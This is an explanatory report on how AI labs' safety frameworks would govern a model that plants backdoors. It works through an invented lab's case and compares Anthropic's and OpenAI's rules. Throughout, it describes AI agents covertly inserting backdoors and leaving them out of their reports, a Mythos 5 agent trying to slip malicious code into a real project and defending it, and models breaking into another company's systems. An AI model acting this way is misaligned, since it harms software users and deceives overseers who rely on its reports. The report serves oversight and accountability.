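# Public accountability for AI labs' decisions about models with dangerous capabilities

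## What would the public hold an AI lab to account for?

A few companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. These companies, called labs or developers, largely decide for themselves what to do when one of their models turns out to be dangerous. Public accountability would mean that people outside the company could find out what it decided and why, question the decision, and hold the company responsible if it broke its commitments. These decisions concern dangerous capabilities, which are things a model can do that could cause severe harm if someone misused them or if the model did them unasked. The usual example is help with biological weapons, but the ability to plant backdoors in software is easier to picture and raises most of the same questions.

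### Backdoors and ordinary bugs

A backdoor is a hidden flaw that someone deliberately puts into software so that they or somebody else can later get in or take control. For example, the login page of an online shop checks the customer's password against its records and opens the account if the two match. Whoever wrote the program could add a line that also opens the account if the password is a certain long string of characters. Customers wouldn't notice, because the page would work as it always did for them. The shop's own tests would pass too, since nobody tests for a password they have never heard of. Anyone who knows the string could then open any account, even years later.

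In October 2026 an attacker put a tampered copy of an extension for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, into a marketplace where programmers download add-ons. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* (2026), hidden code in the copy added the attacker's key to those the programmer's computer accepts, which would let the attacker log in later as that programmer. The copy stayed up for about 11 hours in one code editor's marketplace and reached at most 5,000 of that editor's users.

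Most security holes come from ordinary mistakes, and models make them too. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) describes experiments with coding agents, which are models that write and run code on their own over many steps. The researchers gave agents identical tasks and varied only whether the existing code around them was secure. Across 96 web application tasks and 20 pairs of tasks in real C and C++ projects, agents copied old flaws into new code. Careful instructions reduced the copying but did not stop it. When asked afterwards to review their own work, the agents often recognised the flaws and traced them to the code they had imitated.

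When a lab finds a security hole in code its model wrote, someone has to judge whether it is a backdoor the model put there on purpose or a bug. A company with a launch date has an obvious reason to call it a bug, so an outsider might want to check this judgement before any other.

### Told to, unasked, or for real

"Our model can plant backdoors" may report any of three discoveries, and they call for different responses.

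A dangerous capability may be the ability to plant a backdoor, a hidden way into a program, when told to. Testers check for this by giving the model a program, asking it to add one, and seeing whether reviewers catch the backdoor. Any very good programmer would pass this test, so the danger depends on who gives the instruction. The lab responds by adding safeguards, such as training the model to refuse, limiting who can use it and protecting it from theft.

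It may mean that the model planted a backdoor in a test without being asked. To look for this behaviour, testers typically simulate a workplace with files, messages and an ordinary task, then compare what the model changed with what it reported. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues ran high-stakes simulations of this general kind and in July 2026 described frontier models covertly changing code and helping users commit fraud. Training a model to refuse bad requests does little to prevent an unrequested backdoor, because there is no bad request to refuse. The lab has to work out why the model planted it and whether further training will remove the behaviour or only hide it. Until it knows, it also has to decide how much work to trust the model with.

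If a model has left a security hole in software that people rely on, the urgent job is to trace everything the model wrote, repair it, and tell whoever is running the software.

One awkward case falls between a test and real work. In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing seven models on hacking exercises. It had deliberately left internet access on and switched off the developers' misuse filters. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. In the worst run, an agent using Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. AISI's security team noticed on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and shut down every run within an hour. AISI informed GitHub, which hosts the project, before publishing an account on 4 August.

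Sinan Can Demir, the 24-year-old student who spotted the malicious code, knew none of this. He warned the project's maintainer, then argued with two accounts that defended the change. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) reports that he didn't know they were AI agents and began to doubt his own conclusion. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. AISI also stressed how unusual the conditions were and saw no clear indication of similar activity outside testing. But if the maintainer had accepted the code, the project's users would have had a real backdoor on their machines, regardless of the exercise's purpose.

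Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the AISI exercise in simulated copies to examine a standard reply to results like these, that the model probably thought it was all a game. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were part of the simulation, but on invalid grounds. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies, and they advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour in tests as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. That seems right as a default, because otherwise a lab could explain away nearly any test result it disliked.

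### An invented case

Suppose a developer called Larkfield has a new coding model. Before release, its safety team gives the model 1,000 routine programming jobs in simulated companies. In eleven of them, the model adds a backdoor that nobody requested and leaves it out of its summary of the work. Reviewers look for an innocent explanation, such as old code that the model might have copied, and find none. About 300 Larkfield engineers have been using the model for three weeks, and code it wrote is already running in the company's systems. Nobody has checked that code, so Larkfield does not know whether it contains backdoors too.

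Larkfield then has several decisions to make. It can keep training the model in the hope of removing the behaviour, or stop. It can continue, restrict or end its use of the model inside the company (internal deployment). It can make the model available to outsiders (external deployment), either to a few selected customers or to everyone. If an earlier model on sale turns out to have the same fault, Larkfield can withdraw that model.

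Labs already make choices of this kind. Anthropic's June 2026 system card (the document a lab publishes with a model to report its tests, risks and safeguards) covers two forms of one model, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Everyone can use Fable 5, which has extra safeguards in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, while a small number of trusted partners get Mythos 5 with those safeguards lifted. In August, Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) that the company was using another model, the unreleased Model 2, heavily for its own coding and had no plan to offer it to anyone else.

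METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models as a third-party evaluator, argues in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) that an AI model, unlike a prototype car kept in a garage, can do harm without being released. Thieves can steal its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. An employee can misuse it, or the model can pursue goals that nobody intended, for instance by sabotaging the lab's research. Tests run just before release come too late for all of these. Taking a model off the market stops customers from misusing it, but its weights can still be stolen.

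The sabotage route matters most for Larkfield. If its engineers use the model to write the software that trains and monitors the next one, a backdoor in that software can outlast the model that planted it. Anthropic assessed this possibility in its February 2026 sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, which has a section on code backdoors that would help future misaligned models (those with goals their developers did not intend).

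A lab could reply that it has to use a model to learn what the model does, and internal use does reveal things that a short review misses. Anthropic introduced a 24-hour review for misaligned behaviour before wider internal use of Claude Mythos Preview. But as the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out, Anthropic acknowledged that the most concerning behaviour emerged only later, in monitored internal use. Internal use also means that the risky period can begin, and perhaps end, before anyone outside the lab has heard of the model.

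### What it takes to be accountable

Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, defines accountability in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) as a relationship between an actor and a forum, which may be a court, a parliament, an audit office or even a journalist. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. This definition can be tested, and it is narrower than the way companies and governments often use the word, to mean little more than good conduct.

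Suppose Larkfield lets its 300 engineers carry on, and a regulator hears of it. Larkfield would have to explain why. The regulator could ask who saw the test results and when, and could conclude that the company acted recklessly. The company might then be fined or ordered to stop, or its chief executive might leave. Scholars disagree about whether the definition of accountability should include such sanctions, since some think reporting and debate are enough. Bovens includes them, arguing that the possibility of sanctions distinguishes being held to account from handing over information without commitment. Sanctions can be informal, and the forum doesn't have to impose them itself. For example, an ombudsman can expose a failure and leave parliament to apply the pressure.

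Bovens was writing about the institutions of the European Union, and unlike them, a private company such as Larkfield holds no power delegated by voters. His definition can still apply, because courts and professional bodies also judge people who are not their agents. The obligation to explain oneself is harder to apply, because a minister has to appear before parliament, whereas a company that no law or contract binds can choose whether to explain itself, to whom, and how fully. On Bovens's account, an actor with that much freedom is not yet accountable.

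He also describes a "problem of many hands", in which outsiders can rarely tell who inside an organisation contributed what to a decision. At Larkfield, the safety team might say it sent a warning, the product team might say the warning was vague, and the chief executive might say it never arrived.

Suppose Larkfield discloses its eleven backdoors in a system card. Accountability requires this kind of information, but Bovens explicitly says that transparency alone is not enough, because no particular forum has to examine what is disclosed. A reader of the system card cannot demand the test records or interview the engineers, and Larkfield need not face any consequences even if the reader is appalled.

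A 2026 agreement between Anthropic and METR comes closer. Anthropic signed it after cybersecurity tests that were supposed to run in a simulation reached the open internet by mistake. METR is to investigate, and it gets transcripts, including some from outside the period of the incidents, and can talk to employees, who have permission to share confidential information. This allows real questioning, but Anthropic agreed to it voluntarily, the initial eight weeks can be extended only if both sides consent, and METR cannot penalise anyone.

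Accountability in Bovens's sense concerns past conduct, and he classes consultation beforehand as something else. The public can use information from both before and after the conduct. If Larkfield had announced a year earlier that it would suspend internal use of any model that planted backdoors unasked, then anyone who learned about the 300 engineers could say that it had broken its word. Without the announcement, Larkfield could claim that it had always intended whatever it did. From the announcement alone, people would learn only what the company had intended. Explanation can sometimes come before the conduct too. Bovens mentions ministers who must defend their positions to a parliamentary committee before they travel to Brussels, and who may have to change them if they fail to convince it.

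### The first published plans

In 2023, labs began to publish what are usually called safety frameworks, documents on how a company will assess severe risks and respond to them. A framework sets thresholds, which are levels of capability that call for a stated response, and its response plan sets out what happens when a threshold is reached and who decides. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) traces the idea to METR's own work in 2023. The changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) dates its first version to 19 September 2023. Six large companies published outlines of their safety policies for Britain's summit that November, according to the UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*, and OpenAI adopted its Preparedness Framework by the end of the year. On 21 May 2024, sixteen companies from North America, Europe, the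 Middle East and Asia signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) records their promise that those without a framework would publish one before the next summit, in France in early 2025. By December 2025, METR counted four more signatories and twelve published frameworks.

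Under the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), available in full in AGORA, companies are to set thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable, defined clearly enough to assess whether a model has crossed them. They are also to spell out what they will do if a model crosses a threshold. In the extreme, they commit not to develop or deploy a model at all if they cannot bring the risk back below the threshold.

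The Seoul text gives much less detail on who may hold the companies to their promises. Its accountability clause commits them to internal governance, assigned roles and adequate resources for keeping their commitments. Bovens's *Two Concepts of Accountability* distinguishes accountability as a virtue, a quality we praise in an organisation, from accountability as a mechanism by which a forum can call the organisation to account. The Seoul clause fits the first concept, since it names no forum. The transparency clause lets a company withhold information that would increase risk, or would reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit to society, though the company should still share more with trusted parties such as its home government. Companies must also explain how, "if at all", outsiders help check whether they keep to their frameworks. Larkfield could write that outsiders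 take no part and still comply with all of this. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio welcomed the commitments in the British government's announcement, but said in the same statement that other regulatory measures would have to accompany them.

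## What have the labs said in advance they will do?

If Larkfield had adopted another lab's safety framework word for word before its safety team found the eleven backdoors, what it had to do next would depend on which framework it had picked. Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks are good ones to apply to this case because both labs have written about models that sabotage the work people give them. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 8 July 2026. Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from April 2025. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the document.

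The table below applies both texts to Larkfield's model. It mentions OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a panel of the company's own leaders, and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and elect members of its board.

| Question | Anthropic, version 3.4 | OpenAI, version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model reach a threshold? | Probably, if staff rely on it heavily and it can reach sensitive systems | Not for planting backdoors alone; it must also be very capable in biology or chemistry, hacking or AI research |
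| What follows? | A published assessment of the risk | If the model is a strong enough hacker, safeguards against sabotage before large-scale internal use |
| Is that a commitment? | Yes to reporting; keeping the risk low is an expectation without a guarantee | Yes, but the company judges whether its safeguards are good enough |
| Who decides? | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The chief executive or a delegate, after advice from the Safety Advisory Group |
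| Who can overrule them? | The board and the Trust must approve if comparison with rivals is a major reason for going ahead | The board can reverse any decision |
| What will the public see? | A redacted report every three to six months, and sometimes an extra one within 30 days | Test results and reasoning for "major deployments" |

### Whether the model crosses a threshold

Larkfield's model comes closest to a threshold that Anthropic calls "misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings". A model reaches it when people rely on it heavily, it has extensive access to sensitive assets, and it is at least moderately able to pursue goals by itself and conceal what it is doing. Together, these conditions must make it plausible that the model could carry out sabotage that permanently and substantially raises the odds of a later global catastrophe. Anthropic expects the threshold to apply first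 to models that AI companies use heavily themselves, since those could interfere with their successors.

Under this definition, if Larkfield's model crossed the threshold, it did so when the engineers came to depend on it. The discovery of the backdoors made no difference, because the threshold depends on what the model could do if something directed it towards sabotage, on purpose or by accident, and not on whether anyone has caught it misbehaving. This is safer, because a lab that waits until it finds a backdoor may already be running software that contains several.

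The condition about a global catastrophe is harder to apply. A backdoor in a simulated online shop clearly doesn't meet it, but Larkfield would have to judge whether a backdoor in its own training or monitoring software could meet it. Careful people might disagree about that.

OpenAI sets firm thresholds in three areas, which it calls Tracked Categories: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has a High level, at which a model significantly increases existing risks, and a Critical level, at which it creates a new kind of threat. The scheme covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

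OpenAI places planting backdoors under "Undermining Safeguards", one of the Research Categories it is still studying. This category covers models that deceive people or sabotage safeguards, for instance by writing vulnerabilities into the safeguards' code. It has no threshold of its own. A finding of sabotage requires a response only if the model is already High or Critical in a tracked area, in which case OpenAI must show that its safeguards would work despite the sabotage.

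So under OpenAI's text, Larkfield would first have to ask how good its model is at hacking. A model is High in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. Leaving a backdoor in code it has been asked to write is much easier, so a mediocre coding model could plant all eleven backdoors and stay below the threshold.

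This gap matters less for OpenAI's own recent models. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity that February and designated Astra its first Critical one in September. But the gap would matter a good deal for a lab that copied the framework for a weaker model.

### What the lab would do next

For each threshold, Anthropic lists what it plans to do regardless of other companies' actions, alongside what it recommends for the whole industry. For possible sabotage by its models, it plans to publish Risk Reports describing the models' abilities and tendencies, its monitoring and the overall level of risk. It recommends a stricter standard for the industry, under which a developer should make a strong argument that its models will not carry out such sabotage. Anthropic expects to meet this standard continually but guarantees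 only the reports, because models may get better at detecting and manipulating tests.

Larkfield would have trouble making the strong argument. Anthropic suggests four kinds of support for one:

- internal barriers and code review that deny the model the opportunity
- tests showing that the model cannot commit sabotage unnoticed
- monitoring or restriction of how staff use the model
- evidence that the model has no tendency to deceive or sabotage

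Given the eleven backdoors, Larkfield cannot rely on any claim about the model's tendencies. Its reviewers can only count the backdoors they found, so catching eleven does not show that the model hides them badly. Larkfield cannot rely on barriers and monitoring either, because nobody has checked the code that the model wrote for the engineers.

Larkfield could not honestly claim to meet the standard. Yet nothing in the policy would oblige it to take the model away from its engineers, because Anthropic's promises to delay cover only models that can automate AI research. For other cases, Anthropic writes that it "would strongly consider" pausing. In the policy's changelog for April 2026, Anthropic (2026) made explicit that it can pause whenever it thinks appropriate. Any company already has that freedom, so outsiders learn little from the statement. The first version of the policy went further.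 According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

OpenAI's framework would require more of Larkfield if the model were High in cybersecurity, because it then calls for safeguards against misalignment before "large-scale internal deployment". It gives no figure for "large-scale", so Larkfield would decide for itself whether 300 engineers count. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* adds "probably" to its summary of this rule, so even a close outside reader was unsure about it.

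To satisfy the rule, a company must establish at least one of five claims. The company can show that the model is unable to act alone for long enough to cause severe harm, that the model applies human values even in unfamiliar situations, or that it reliably follows instructions. The company can also show that people and monitoring systems will catch and stop harmful actions, or that the model lacks the access it would need to cause such harm.

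Larkfield can no longer rely on the claims about values and instructions, and a model that completes whole programming jobs can clearly act alone, so only monitoring and restricted access remain. OpenAI suggests a demanding test for monitors, in which testers train a deliberately hostile model, or play one themselves, and measure how much of the bad behaviour the monitor catches. If Larkfield's monitors passed, it could keep using its model despite knowing that the model planted backdoors.

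Anthropic's recommendation would also allow that, and there is a case for it, since banks employ people who might steal and rely on checks to catch them. But nearly all the safety then comes from the checks, and Larkfield started using the model before it had any checks in place.

OpenAI's general test is whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI promised stronger requirements for what that phrase means in practice. The framework lists the evidence that the Safety Advisory Group must weigh, including the risk that other companies' models already pose. But it sets no limit on the remaining risk, so someone who had seen all of Larkfield's test results still couldn't tell from the text whether the safeguards would pass.

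The bluntest wording in either document says that OpenAI is to "halt further development" of models at the Critical level until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. But OpenAI can end the halt by writing the standard, and nobody else has to agree that the standard is high enough. AI Lab Watch noted that OpenAI had not yet worked out its response to Critical capabilities. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), OpenAI announced that it could no longer rule out that Astra had reached it. Eleven days later, the company announced the rewrite.

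That second announcement, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), contains a much more definite rule than any in the framework. It applies when models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools during tests or reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks for rewards. If monitoring flags a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish conclusively within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

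Under this rule, doubt leads to a pause, so the people who want to continue have to prove their case. Anyone with access to the records could also check whether the teams followed it. The rule would have worked well for Larkfield for the first half hour. After that, Larkfield would have needed to know who could restart the work and on what evidence, and OpenAI's post has no general rule for either.

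### Who decides

Anthropic's own experts first assess the risks and draft the Risk Report. The company then collects criticism from other staff and usually from trusted outsiders. The draft and the criticism go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member responsible for carrying out the policy. These two decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do with the model. The policy has no rule for a disagreement between them. Afterwards they send their decision, the report and the internal criticism to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

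The board and the Trust therefore usually hear of a decision after the chief executive and the officer have made it. They must approve it beforehand only when a comparison with rivals plays a major role in the decision to go ahead. The policy contains no general procedure for Anthropic's board to reverse a decision about a model, though the board, like any company's, can pressure or replace the chief executive.

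On 29 April 2026, version 3.2 gave the Trust the power to request an external review of all or part of a Risk Report. It also requires Anthropic to get the Trust's approval for its choice of reviewers and to brief the Trust regularly. These powers would matter to Larkfield because its case would not automatically trigger a review. Anthropic has to hold one only when a report covers a model that can automate AI research and the public version leaves out so much that readers could not meaningfully judge the conclusions. A model that plants backdoors but can't yet replace the research staff doesn't qualify. A trustee who had heard about the backdoors in a briefing could still press the Trust to request a review, but the review may be private, so the public might never learn its result.

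OpenAI's process has more formal steps:

1. Staff run automated tests and send the results to the Safety Advisory Group in a Capabilities Report.
2. The group decides whether the model has crossed a threshold, or asks for deeper tests.
3. If the model has crossed one, staff describe the planned protections in a Safeguards Report.
4. The group recommends going ahead, testing the safeguards further, or changing them.
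5. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, makes the final decision and may accept whatever risk remains.
6. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision and demand information, and the board may reverse it "where necessary".

The advisory group has little independence. OpenAI's leadership appoints its members for one-year terms and chooses its chair, who makes any final decisions for it. Under the framework, the group should keep its recommendations as targeted and non-disruptive as possible. Leadership can also decide without the group, which "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". This has some justification, since a group that could stall might delay an urgent safety measure as easily as a launch. But it leaves only the board with written authority to stop OpenAI's chief executive.

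Both texts at least make it hard to spread the blame. If Larkfield had copied either one, its chief executive could not say afterwards that the product team had let the engineers carry on. Bovens's problem of many hands would narrow to what the chief executive knew.

That question depends on what staff can see and report. Anthropic shares its unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees. Until July 2026 it promised the unredacted reports to all staff with regular clearance, but those staff now get a version with minimal redactions. Staff can report possible breaches anonymously and choose who receives the report. One option is an executive who doesn't answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer. If a complaint concerns that officer, a board member must be among the recipients. When Anthropic confirms a breach that involves a material safety risk, it must tell the board promptly and "may"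 tell the public.

OpenAI employees can ask for a summary of the test results and of the advisory group's recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive information. They can also raise concerns about breaches. OpenAI promises to track and investigate these concerns, but the framework doesn't commit it to telling anyone outside the company.

### What outsiders would get to read

Anthropic's Risk Reports grew out of the narrower sabotage risk report. The company's earlier policy required a written case about misalignment once a model crossed a threshold for automating AI research. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic also promised to write a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable. In February 2026 it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed that threshold, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and depended on judgements more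 subjective than it would like. It published the sabotage risk report for Opus 4.6 on 10 February.

This was a sensible way to handle doubt. Anthropic did much of what crossing the threshold would have required, rather than spending weeks arguing over whether the model was just above or just below it, and gave outsiders a written account. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy required regular Risk Reports for all the company's publicly available models.

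An Anthropic Risk Report must set out the evidence about each model, the safeguards in place, the remaining risk, and why the company thinks the benefits justify that risk. It must also describe notable departures from the safeguards described in the previous report. Reports come out every three to six months and cover some models that only staff use. They include such a model if it carries out large-scale, fully autonomous research, or if Anthropic determines that it could pose risks from misalignment or automated research that significantly exceed those in the previous report.

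If Larkfield had copied these rules, it would have to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that its internal model posed significantly greater risks than any model it had already analysed publicly. The discovery of the backdoors would not start the 30 days, so a slow or reluctant company could delay the analysis by putting off that determination. It could also conclude that the new model was about as risky as the last one and say nothing until the next regular report.

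Even so, the regular report would eventually have to cover the 300 engineers. Anthropic commits to revisiting decisions it made between reports to use risky models internally, explaining how it made them, and discussing whether they still look reasonable given what it has learned since. This comes closer than anything else in the two frameworks to a duty to justify past conduct. An outsider could compare Larkfield's explanation with whatever came out later.

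Anthropic may redact the public version of a report to comply with the law, protect trade secrets or privacy, or avoid spreading dangerous information. It must disclose that each redaction exists and aims to explain it briefly. When a report gets outside review, Anthropic sends it to the reviewer within a week of submitting it to the board and the Trust, and asks for public comments within 30 days. Reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the individuals who do the work and their superiors can't have close personal relationships with anyone there. Reviewers must protect confidential information but may otherwise publish what they like, including criticism of the company's conduct.

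The reviewer, however, mainly receives the report. Anthropic expects to spend some time answering questions, but the policy gives the reviewer no right to the underlying test records. A reviewer of Larkfield would read the company's nearly unredacted description of the eleven backdoors but would have to ask to see the code. About once a year, Anthropic also commissions an outside check on whether it followed its main procedures. That check would cover whether a report came out on time, but not whether Larkfield was right to leave the model with its engineers.

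For "major deployments", OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its tests, the results in each tracked category, its reasons for deploying the model and, if the model is above the High level, information about safeguards. It can redact or summarise this information to protect safety or intellectual property. The framework doesn't define a major deployment. If Larkfield took the term to mean release to customers, it could keep its model in-house for a year and publish nothing about it. OpenAI also decides whether to use outside testers. It will bring them in if it thinks a deployment warrants deeper testing and if such testing is available and feasible.

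### When a rival is less careful

Both companies have said in writing how a competitor's behaviour could change their own. OpenAI allows itself to lower its safeguards in an area if another developer releases a model at the High or Critical level in that area without comparable protections. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also publicly acknowledge the change, stay more protective than the competitor, and share information to support that claim.

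The idea makes sense for misuse, because a careful lab's refusals protect fewer people once criminals can get help with an attack from a careless lab's model. It makes much less sense for sabotage, because a backdoor in Larkfield's monitoring software does the same damage whatever other companies have released. Yet the clause also covers safeguards against misaligned models inside the company, since OpenAI includes them in its cybersecurity safeguards. The only limit is the condition about overall risk, and OpenAI itself judges whether that condition is met.

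If many labs adopted the same clause, no two of them could use each other as an excuse, since each has to stay more protective than the lab it points to. But all of them could lower their protections to just above those of the least careful lab in the market.

Anthropic commits to a lower minimum and promises to do more if certain things are true of its rivals. It reasons that if one developer paused while others continued with weak protections, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its chance to do safety research and advance the public benefit. The company wrote that this had not happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for.

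Anthropic promises to delay development and deployment in two situations. The first is when it has or will soon have a model that can automate AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It will then delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs. Anthropic promises to make a significant effort, but not necessarily to delay, if a competitor only adopts one better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost.

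Neither promise to delay covers a close race against a rival with weak protections, the case that worries Anthropic in its own argument. Instead, the policy requires disclosure if Anthropic judges that AI systems like its own are imposing a high level of risk and justifies going ahead partly by comparison with rivals. Anthropic must then publish the comparison, explain how much it influenced the decision, and describe what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the comparison played a major role, the board and the Trust must both approve the report.

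Anthropic's arrangement is better for outsiders because it requires a second signature, so at least one body with no financial interest in the launch has to agree. Under OpenAI's clause, the chief executive can make the change alone unless the board steps in. Both arrangements depend heavily on what one company knows about another's safeguards, and Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

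### How far an outsider could predict the response

A reader of Anthropic's policy could predict with fair confidence who would sign the decision about Larkfield's model and roughly when a report would appear. A reader of OpenAI's framework could predict which committee would see the test results. They could not predict from either document whether the engineers would still be using the model on Monday, which is probably what they would most want to know.

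Anthropic tried to be more exact in its first policy, which set a three-month interval for tests and required a safety margin between current models and the next threshold. In October 2024 the company reported on its first year under the policy and listed where it had fallen short. It had finished one round of tests three days late. In one area it had not designed the tests to establish the margin, because its methods could not predict one with confidence. Anthropic judged that none of these lapses posed more than minimal risk, and concluded among other things that its policy needed more flexibility. The new version extended the interval to six months.

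The three-day delay harmed nobody, but it was clearly a breach because the rule contained a number. Breaches of the current policy would be much harder to see. Anthropic now writes that it cannot say in advance, in highly specific detail, which tests will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold or which safeguards will then be enough, and that fixed lists of controls proved too rigid. It asks instead for strong arguments for safety, but admits that developers may have very different ideas of good risk assessment. It would prefer third parties to determine which arguments are adequate, but until they do, Anthropic decides whether its own argument is strong.

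Labs have a reasonable case for keeping their tests flexible, so that they can change them as knowledge improves. A lab that fixed its tests in 2023 would now be running some that measure the wrong thing, and staff who know a rule is pointless learn to ignore rules. The case is weaker for leaving unspecified who must stop using a model, and for how long, after a finding like Larkfield's, since neither depends much on the state of the science.

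The texts also change often. Five versions of Anthropic's policy took effect between 24 February and 8 July 2026. Anthropic (2026) said when it announced the first that it wanted to make its decisions more transparent and accountable, and some later changes, such as the Trust's new powers, serve that aim. Its board must approve each change after consulting the Trust, and the company publishes the new text and a list of differences. But it can publish them on the day the change takes effect, so outsiders have no guaranteed time to object. Google DeepMind (2025) narrowed its framework's thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, to the threats that need the strictest governance. On 17 April 2026 it added another kind of threshold, Tracked Capability Levels, in certain domains.

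OpenAI changed its Preparedness Framework less often, but during 2026 it spread its plans over several other documents. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance framework for legal requirements and called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach. By August it was writing that it needed a broader approach that "builds on and extends beyond" the Preparedness Framework. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that labs should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, and said that OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify the practice. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* followed in November, with separate measures for research, internal deployment and release. If Larkfield had copied OpenAI, it would by then have had to read five documents before telling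 its engineers whether to stop.

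## Did the labs follow their published plans when dangerous models arrived?

Until 2026, most accusations that a lab had ignored its own plan were about late or missing documents. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its model card, Google's name for a system card, about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a system card, saying it wasn't a frontier model. Outsiders could easily spot these lapses by checking whether a document had been published. Lapses became harder to spot in 2026, when the labs had models that might be too dangerous to sell or even to continue training.

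### OpenAI and Astra

On 6 August 2026 OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, a model it was still developing. OpenAI counts a model as Critical in cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected, important systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. A model also counts if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a broad goal. OpenAI's framework requires it to halt development at this level until it has set a Critical standard for safeguards.

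| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did | When it told the public |
|---|---|---|
| July and August | Paused some training for two weeks after its models broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face | 18 August |
| 6 August | Concluded that Astra might be Critical | 7 August |
| 7 August | Said it was pausing work on Astra that fell short of new security rules | Same day |
| 18 August | Said it was keeping its largest planned training run on hold while smaller runs and tests continued | Same day |
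| 28 August | Restarted the large run | 1 September |
| 1 September | Designated Astra Critical and judged its safeguards good enough for release | Same day |
| 3 September | Released Astra with restricted hacking functions | Same day |

The public heard of the original suspicion within a day. OpenAI gave the news to a reporter first, and a White House official said in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* that the company had informed the administration voluntarily. The restart got less attention. OpenAI mentioned it four days afterwards, in the announcement where it called Astra Critical.

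According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's leadership decided that the safeguards were sufficient for launch after a recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group. This was the procedure OpenAI had published. But in its announcements about pausing and restarting work, OpenAI wrote only that "we" had done so. The announcements don't show who approved the restart or whether the advisory group was involved.

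eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* explains that ordinary users received a version that refuses advanced hacking tasks, such as writing a working demonstration of an attack. A small group of testers got wider access for defensive work.

### Did OpenAI halt development?

OpenAI did not halt in the everyday sense. It stopped the work that failed its new security rules and continued the rest. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that both OpenAI and Anthropic were slowing some things down, "but neither is stopping". In September, OpenAI described its two-week pause as a response to the Hugging Face incident, which did not involve Astra. The pause is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI was carrying out the halt.

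Whether OpenAI broke its promise depends on when the promise took effect. In August the company only suspected that Astra was Critical. It had promised extra safeguards during development for models it expected to reach that level, and it began adding them within a day. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* also says that Critical models require safeguards during development. By 1 September, when OpenAI made the designation official, it had new rules for isolating, monitoring and testing Astra. It could therefore say that it had already specified the safeguards and that no halt was needed.

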